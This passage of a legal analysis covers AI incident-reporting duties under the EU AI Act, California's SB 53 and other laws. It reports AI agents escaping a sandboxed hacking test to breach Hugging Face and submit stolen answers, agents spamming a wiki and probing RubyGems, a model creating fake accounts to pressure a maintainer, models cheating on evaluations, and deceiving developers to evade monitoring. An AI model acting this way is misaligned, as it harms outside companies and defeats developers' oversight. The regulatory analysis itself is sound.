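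A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The draft's examples of such changes include updating the software involved and modifying log files, which an engineer might do within an hour of finding a fault.

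### Working through a hiring agent's failure

Suppose a German retail chain uses an agent to screen applications for warehouse jobs. The vendor launched the agent in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The agent processes 10,000 applications, including 1,000 from people with Turkish names. It rejects 80% of the applicants with Turkish names but only 50% of equally qualified applicants with other names, so about 300 people lost a chance they should have had. An analyst at the chain notices the pattern on 1 March 2028.

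*Is the system high-risk?* Yes, because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications. The Act makes an exception for some narrow tasks, but this system doesn't qualify because it profiles people.

*Which role does each firm hold?* The vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain had instead adapted a general office agent to screen applicants, it would probably be the provider.

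*Did a listed harm occur?* EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in hiring, and the draft uses almost the same case as an example. A pattern affecting 300 people is probably large enough to require a report. If the agent had wrongly rejected only one person, the rejection would be just as unlawful, but the draft suggests nobody would have to report it.

*Is there a causal link?* The draft also uses this situation as an example of indirect causation, as long as the chain considers only the applicants that the agent lets through. The link would be weaker if recruiters had read every rejected application and agreed with the agent.

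*Which deadline applies?* Under the draft's interpretation, the chain has until 2 March to tell the vendor, and must then inform any importer or distributor and the German authority. If the vendor counts from the day the chain found the pattern, it must report by 16 March at the latest, or on 6 March if it concludes that day that the agent is the likely cause. If the agent is rejecting the same group in France and Poland at the same time, the failure may be a widespread infringement, and the vendor's deadline would be 3 March.

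Before fixing the agent, the vendor should save a copy of the system and its logs and tell the authority what it plans to change. The chain can stop using the agent immediately. The authority must pass the report to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission.

If the same thing happened in December 2026, the discrimination would still be illegal, but neither firm would have to report it under Articles 73 or 26. Only the developer of the underlying model might have to, if its model had systemic risk and helped cause the rejections. The developer probably wouldn't find out unless the vendor or the chain told it.

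### The duty for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires them to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's only deadline for these reports is "without undue delay".

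The European Commission acknowledges in the draft guidance that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, while this duty, under Article 55, is about models. The Commission points developers to its separate guidelines on general-purpose models and to Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice.

Under Commitment 9, developers must look for serious incidents as well as report them. They should check sources such as news stories, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and the companies that build on their models to report problems. The initial report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, who was affected and which model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports should eventually include an analysis of the root cause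 and any related patterns, such as those in data on near misses. Developers must keep their records for at least five years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. A developer that has not signed it still has the duty in Article 55, but must show in some other way that it complies. It could argue that the Code's deadlines do not bind it, but it would have to explain why a longer delay was not "undue".

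The Commission has published a reporting template for these incidents. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This should make reporting a little less risky, though a claimant could still use the report's facts in court.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes escalating powers, starting with requests for documents and information under Article 91. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the AI Office can also require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so a developer needs to check each model separately. The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets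 its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

### What OpenAI told the EU

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. If so, OpenAI reported the breach within about a day of realising on 20 July that its agents were responsible, inside the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks.

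Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have explained which harm the report was based on. The breach did not obviously cause any of the harms in Article 3(49), so the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches is the most likely basis. OpenAI may also have reported the breach as a precaution.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the reporting rules therefore probably don't cover the breach. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, replies that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also consider the breach reportable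 but warn that future incidents may not be.

The argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is fairly strong, because the exemption covers only testing before a model's release. But a more capable, unreleased model also took part, and if it had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape very well. MLex (2026) reports that the incidents led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the EU should update the Act to cover models that are still in testing. Without a change, the reporting duty could be weakest for a laboratory's newest and most capable models.

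OpenAI did not report two other episodes: the takeover of DSEwiki and a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, and say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

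Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty quite narrowly. This is plausible, but a narrow reading could still be correct. Thousands of unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned website are a nuisance, but it would be hard to call them serious harm to property. The RubyGems case is less clear, because it depends on what the agents were trying to do, which is disputed. OpenAI currently makes the first judgement about that, and the AI Office learned of the dispute only because outsiders had investigated.

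The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises an earlier Euronews report. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that they cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests were still in the news on 24 November, when Uuk (2026)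 reviewed developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Penalties for not reporting

The fine for staying silent depends on who fails to report and who supervises them.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A provider supervised by a national authority does not report a high-risk system's serious incident | Each member state decides |
| A provider supervised by the AI Office does not report a high-risk system's serious incident | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
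| A deployer of a high-risk system does not inform the provider or the authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| A firm gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about an AI system in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |
| A developer does not report a serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, or does not answer a formal request for information | €15 million or 3% |

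The limit is normally the higher figure, but for small and medium-sized firms, the limit on fines related to AI systems is the lower one. Where the 3% limit applies, a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face a fine of at most €600,000, while a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face €600 million.

The table's first row is surprising because Article 99(4) of the Act, which lists the breaches that carry the €15 million limit, includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not the provider's duty in Article 73. Article 99(4) does cover a provider that has no procedure for reporting serious incidents, because the Act requires one as part of quality management. If a provider has a procedure but ignores it, the penalty depends on national law, which must still set penalties that are effective and dissuasive. For systems under the AI Office, the European Union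 closed this gap in the Omnibus by applying the higher fines to a breach of any applicable provision, including those Article 99(4) omits.

A firm may worry more about a request for information than about the fine for not reporting. In the earlier cost model, a request raises the chance that a hidden failure will become known. If a provider of an AI system supervised by the AI Office refuses to answer a binding request, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the provider's average daily turnover.

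### Unclear thresholds, self-investigation and failures among several agents

The threshold for a serious incident has drawn criticism since before the Act took effect. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questioned how firms could judge seriousness uniformly when the whole reporting process depends on that judgement. The examples in the draft guidance address some of this, but the guidance also limits fundamental rights reports to "large-scale" breaches, a term that is itself vague. In many cases, a firm that does not want to report can still find a defensible reason not to, and often no one else will have enough information to dispute it.

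Another criticism is that firms investigate themselves. Article 73 requires the provider to find the cause of its own incident and does not require an independent investigation. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face breach came from the company responsible. Outside researchers later investigated, but only because OpenAI gave them access.

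Regulators can investigate if they choose to. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect a firm's premises, order the firm to keep data and explain its systems, and appoint independent experts. National authorities have similar powers to inspect and demand documents. These powers are substantial, but a regulator with a small staff will use them in only a few cases, and it must first suspect that the provider's account is incomplete.

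The Act is harder to apply to failures that involve several agents. Suppose a hiring agent asks another company's agent to check applicants' qualifications. The checking agent marks foreign degrees as "not found", and the hiring agent rejects anyone whose degree it cannot confirm. Both agents are working as designed, so each provider can truthfully say that its own system worked, but together they exclude most immigrants. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of "an AI system". The OECD's definition, which the European Commission quotes in the draft guidance, fits this case better because it covers a series of events involving "one or more AI systems".

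The Commission could reply that the Act already covers indirect causes. The exclusion required both agents, so both providers might have to report it. The draft also counts "unexpected system behaviour" as an incident, even if nothing has malfunctioned. But each provider would first have to discover the pattern, and the checking agent's provider never sees who gets a job.

The Act helps somewhat if one agent is a component of the other, because the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made a breach of this duty subject to the €15 million fine. If the two agents belong to unrelated companies and interact only when one contacts the other, their providers would have no such agreement. Each provider could send an accurate report to a different national authority, and the cause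 would become clear only if the Commission, which receives notice of both reports, compared them.

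## Checking whether California, New York or Illinois requires a report

California, New York and Illinois require only companies that train the most powerful AI models to report failures. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It would not require the dental software company to file a report even if the company were in San Francisco and its agent had permanently destroyed every clinic's bookings. The firm that trained the model might have to report the failure, but only if it fitted one of four narrow definitions. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definitions, so a firm checking all three laws can start with California's.

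### Which companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other later training. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk, so some models fall under the EU's reporting duty but not California's. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

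All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain risks to the state, and only they face the Act's civil penalties.

A company that adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. It is less clear whether the original developer must report harm caused by an adapted version. According to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three business groups wanted the law to exclude models that unaffiliated firms had substantially modified. The final text has no such exclusion and covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models.

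The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A laboratory that runs agents for the federal government would need to check its contract before deciding what the Act requires.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
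- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control.** A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

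A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Property can be intangible, so a deleted database could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

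The first three categories require actual harm. If hackers stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to tell California, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days. SB 53's employee protections define the theft category more broadly, to include property damage, but that definition does not apply to the developer's duty to report.

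Even when someone is injured, it can be unclear whether SB 53 requires a report, because the law does not define "loss of control". Suppose that in March 2027 a hospital's agent, built on a frontier model, changes a patient's prescription and the patient becomes seriously ill. If the hospital had barred the agent from changing prescriptions, the developer might accept that this was a loss of control. If the agent had permission but misread the dose, the developer could call it an ordinary error and report nothing. SB 53 would not require the hospital to report in either case, and the developer might never hear about the patient.

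The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, but all of its conditions must be met. One is that the developer must be the target of the deception. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts during the British test in July 2026 to pressure a software maintainer, not Anthropic, so that conduct alone would not qualify. An agent that lied to its user about deleting a database would not qualify either, unless the lie also helped it get around the developer's controls.

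### Deadlines and contents

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee's analysis indicates that the developer must still report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

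The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes three months to notice it is not late. "Discovering" could mean either learning of the event or realising that it qualifies as a reportable incident. A developer can know within hours that an agent has left its test environment but may need weeks to work out whether it deceived anyone. The cautious approach is to count from when the developer learns of the event and send an amended report later, which the Act allows.

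The state's reporting form asks for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The Act does not require a developer to identify the victims, the cause or the remedy. LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that state laws also do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could therefore file an accurate report in a few sentences and delete the agent's logs on its usual schedule, unless another law or a lawsuit required it to keep them.

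The second item, an explanation of why the event meets the definition, may discourage reports in doubtful cases. To report an event in the deception category as a precaution, a developer has to state that its own model has shown an increased risk of catastrophe. Few lawyers would want a client to put that in writing unless they were confident the law required it.

### Who can see a report, and who else can send one

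Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a public records request. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. Nothing in SB 53, including the exemption, stops a court from using a report as evidence.

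From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the developers. Very few companies train models above the threshold, so the office may have to choose between a vague summary and one detailed enough that readers could guess which developer was involved.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders face the same four questions. The researchers who reconstructed the DSEwiki posts, for example, would have struggled to explain why thousands of unwanted edits were a critical safety incident. The Act encourages developers to volunteer reports about models below the computing threshold.

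Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could learn of some near misses from these summaries. For example, a laboratory whose agents had repeatedly left their test environments might mention this even if no single episode was reportable.

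But the duty covers only assessments that a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments, or make them less rigorous, if the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 reduces this problem a little, because a large developer must publish how it assesses internal risks and can be penalised for not following its own framework. The summaries are also harder to share than incident reports. The Act gives access only to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision that lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of government does not mention the summaries.

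### Penalties

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one unreported incident would be 0.005% of that revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

The penalty therefore makes little difference to a large developer's decision. In the earlier cost model, suppose that disclosing a failure would cost a developer $200 million and being exposed after staying silent would cost $600 million. Staying silent has the lower expected cost if the chance of exposure is below 33.33%. Adding a $1 million penalty to the cost of exposure lowers that threshold to 33.28%.

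A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under SB 53 for ignoring it. The attorney general might still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face the same penalty for breaking this rule. A developer's own framework can create further obligations. For example, if a large developer's framework commits it to telling the state about near misses, breaking that commitment could cost it $1 million, even though SB 53 itself does not require near-miss reports.

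### Applying the test to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face does not fit any of the categories that require harm, because nobody was injured and the known losses are far below $1 billion. It fits the deception category much more closely. The table draws mainly on Arnold and Llerena's analysis of each condition in that category.

| Condition | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons to doubt it |
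|---|---|---|
| The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI | They got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding what they did |
| They did so to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring | They left an environment that was supposed to have no internet access | Getting past a control does not count unless it involves deception |
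| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company | The models were taking a test of their hacking skills at the time |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction | The harm was limited, and most improvements in AI capabilities raise the risk somewhat |

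Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But one could reasonably argue that the breach met it. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the three kinds of conduct in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, and a model that attacks a real company on its own initiative has shown that it will carry out such an attack, not just that it can. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which include warning the government when models develop dangerous capabilities.

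A developer could be unsure about every condition and still conclude with some confidence that it owed no report, because a report is required only if the breach meets all four. As a hypothetical example, if a lawyer thought there was an 80% chance that the breach met each of the first three conditions and a 30% chance that it met the last, and treated the conditions as independent, the chance that it met all four would be about 15%.

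California also concluded that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A developer is unlikely to be punished for failing to report something that the state has said it did not have to report, although the state's position is not a court ruling. California later sued OpenAI over the breach, but CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) describes a case about inadequate safeguards.

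The state's position is slightly at odds with what the governor's office has said since. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from 18 November, refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and warns that the risk of catastrophic events will grow without better oversight. Both positions can be right, since a series of incidents may be alarming even if no single one demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But SB 53 requires developers to judge each incident separately.

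California might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August. By then it had published more than the state's four questions require. Those questions don't cover the information that would have helped officials most, such as how long the agents went unnoticed and whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI.

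### How New York and Illinois differ

Arnold and Llerena report that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. An event that doesn't meet California's definition should therefore not meet the other two, unless regulators or courts interpret the same words differently. The states differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. Developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill that lawmakers first passed. The duty starts on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

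New York's office can also issue regulations, which may matter more than the shorter deadline. California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to clarify what counts as deception or increased risk. SB 53 lets it make regulations on incident reporting only to specify which federal standards developers can follow instead of the state's.

Illinois also chose a 72-hour deadline. According to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, SB 315 as passed by lawmakers shortens this to 24 hours if there may be an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm. The largest developers would also have to publish annual summaries of independent safety tests of their models, which could reveal weaknesses that never caused a reportable incident. Developers should check the agency, penalties and start date in the signed act rather than in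 accounts of the bill.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example learns of the patient's illness on 20 March 2027 and decides that the incident was a reportable loss of control. The developer would have until 4 April to report to California, but only until 23 March to report to New York. A developer covered by all three laws will probably prepare one report within 72 hours and adapt it for each state.

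Three agencies could hold confidential reports of the same event, or of similar events at different companies, without comparing them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would help only if the developer had filed a report.

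Federal rules could eventually replace some state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal standard, which can be guidance as well as binding law. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it has violated SB 53. Other states may also pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

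### The case for and against a narrow threshold

California's threshold is narrow partly because lawmakers narrowed it. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to those that actually caused harm, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. However, they lowered the bar for a catastrophe, from more than 100 deaths in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

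Even after these changes, business groups thought the reporting duty was too strict. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that developers might not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error was excessive, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries developers send to the state. In Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the bill's disclosure and reporting requirements vague and said they would add to companies' operational burdens.

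A developer can file a short report within 15 days and amend it later, so it does not need to know everything by the deadline. The objection about vagueness is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to the deception category. A duty to report every death or every theft of a model's weights would be broader than the present law and easier to understand.

The best argument for a narrow threshold is probably that a broad one would bury important reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks. If a developer ran 10,000 tests a month, its models tried to deceive it in 1% of them, and it had to report every attempt, that developer alone would file 100 reports a month. Most would describe behaviour that researchers already understood. The condition about catastrophic risk is a crude way to exclude such cases, but a law that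 covers deception needs some way to exclude them.

This argument does not justify excluding events as unusual as the Hugging Face breach. Even if several developers each reported 80 incidents, roughly the number California says OpenAI admitted to, a small office could read the resulting few hundred short reports.

There is also a case for starting with a modest law and expanding it as evidence accumulates. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026), describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma, because acting early could entrench bad policies while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to help by producing evidence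 that lawmakers can use later. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would legally require safety practices that leading developers already followed, so that competition would not push them to disclose less.

But the incident threshold works against that aim. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to mass casualties and enormous losses gives the government little information it would not get anyway. They object to the deception category because the law requires a report only if a model deceived its developer and poses a greater risk, and officials often need a report to find out whether those things are true. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient reasons to report, but not necessary ones, and would require reports of model theft even if it had caused no harm. I find this persuasive for California in particular, because its report has only four required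 items, so requiring it more often would add little work.

### Pressure to change California's law

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger law after the breach. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the request on 25 August, the day before the company published its full account of the breach. A company in OpenAI's position has mixed reasons to want a stronger law. Clearer rules would help it avoid some arguments about what it should have disclosed, and if the rules also bound its competitors, it would no longer be disclosing more than they do.

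In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 1047 would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told CalMatters that Newsom should have accepted the original draft. Newsom's order asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and told agencies to speed up two new laws on independent assessment. One creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

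California legislators also pressed for change at a committee hearing in October, where they questioned AI executives and experts and called for a comprehensive set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the governor's press release, they would expand incident reporting and have the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely set for themselves. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

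Independent testing could improve incident reporting even if the definition stayed the same, because an outside tester might notice failures that a developer missed or preferred not to classify as incidents. But the recommendations are not law, and a developer that has a failure in December 2026 must still apply the current threshold. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what happens to the recommendations.

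Two official documents are due on 1 January 2027. One is California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists it among the reports that state agencies must submit to the legislature. If the summary contains few or no incidents, that will mostly be because of the threshold for what counts, since California has already said that its best-known case did not qualify. The other document is the state Department of Technology's review of who SB 53 should cover. The department must consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the Act does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

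## Checking other laws and US federal policy

The EU AI Act and the US frontier AI laws would not require the dental software company to report its deleted bookings. But if its customers were clinics in Ireland, it would have to tell them, and the clinics might then have to notify Ireland's data protection regulator within 72 hours. These duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018 and does not mention AI agents. An ordinary deployer is more likely to have to report a failure under a law like the GDPR than under an AI law.

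| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | An agent failure that would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the data protection authority | An agent permanently deletes patients' records |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | A significant incident affecting data or services | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72, to a national cybersecurity body | An agent's faulty update takes a hospital's systems offline |
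| DORA (EU finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 after becoming aware, to the financial regulator | An agent corrupts payment records and halts payments |
| California's breach law (other states vary) | Businesses that hold residents' personal information | Someone acquires certain unencrypted information without authorisation | 30 days after discovery, to the residents; larger breaches also go to the attorney general | An agent emails customers' Social Security numbers to a stranger |
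| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the United States | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement, in a public filing | An agent exposes most of a company's customer data online |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Many critical infrastructure organisations | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred, to the US cybersecurity agency | A hacker hijacks a utility's agent and shuts down its pumps |

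### Personal data in the EU

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The destruction or loss can be accidental, and European regulators' guidance already treats accidental deletion as a breach. There seems to be no reason to treat a deletion differently because an AI agent issued the command.

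In the dental example, the clinics decide how to use their patients' data, so they must notify the regulator. The software company only handles the data for them and must tell the clinics "without undue delay". The regulators' guidance treats the clinics as aware once the company has told them. If the company told them at 9 a.m. on Monday, they would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the regulator.

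A clinic need not notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the company restored every booking on Saturday while the clinics were closed, the clinics could reasonably decide that nobody was at risk. They would find that much harder to argue if a patient with an infection missed treatment on Monday. Either way, each clinic must keep a record of the breach, which the regulator can inspect. If the breach is likely to create a high risk, the clinic must generally tell its patients too. The fine for failing to notify can be up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

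In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting the duty to breaches likely to create a high risk. The proposal was separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. A firm should keep planning for the 72-hour deadline unless it has confirmed that the change is law.

### Disruption to essential and financial services

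NIS2, an EU directive, covers failures that involve no personal data. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that computer systems provide. The definition does not require an attacker. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

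For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, one EU threshold for a significant incident is a direct loss of €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Suppose the dental software company has 60 employees, a turnover of €6 million and a product that counts as a cloud service. Its threshold would be €300,000, so a deletion that cost it €350,000 would be significant. With only 20 employees, the company would normally be too small for NIS2 to apply. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline, so the company would need to check the rules where it is based.

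NIS2 also defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily. A company that stopped its agent just before a deletion could therefore report the near miss to its national cybersecurity body.

Financial firms follow DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, instead of NIS2's reporting rules. DORA has applied since January 2025 and has the shortest deadlines in the table, but only for major incidents. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access or crosses at least two other thresholds. These include more than 10% of the service's clients affected, more than two hours of downtime and losses above €100,000. If a bank's agent corrupted payment records and left 15% of the bank's payment customers unable to pay anyone for three hours, the bank would have to report it. If the same agent wrongly refused 200 loans without disrupting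 any service, DORA would probably not require a report.

### Breach notices and securities filings in the United States

Every US state has a law that requires businesses to tell people about certain data breaches. These laws mostly deal with stolen or exposed information, so they usually don't apply when data is only deleted. California's law, for example, applies when someone acquires personal information without authorisation and so compromises its security. An agent that deleted a million customer records would not trigger it, but one that emailed a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers to the wrong person probably would.

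California's law also excludes information that "an employee or agent" of a business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. A company whose AI agent read files it did not need might still try to rely on this exception, or argue that the company already held the information and nobody new had acquired it.

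US dental clinics and their software suppliers would also have to check the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. It too defines a notifiable breach as improper access, use or disclosure, and an accidental deletion would not obviously qualify. But HIPAA also requires suppliers to tell clinics about security incidents, including the unauthorised destruction of records. The company might therefore have to report the deletion to the clinics even if nobody had to notify the government or the patients.

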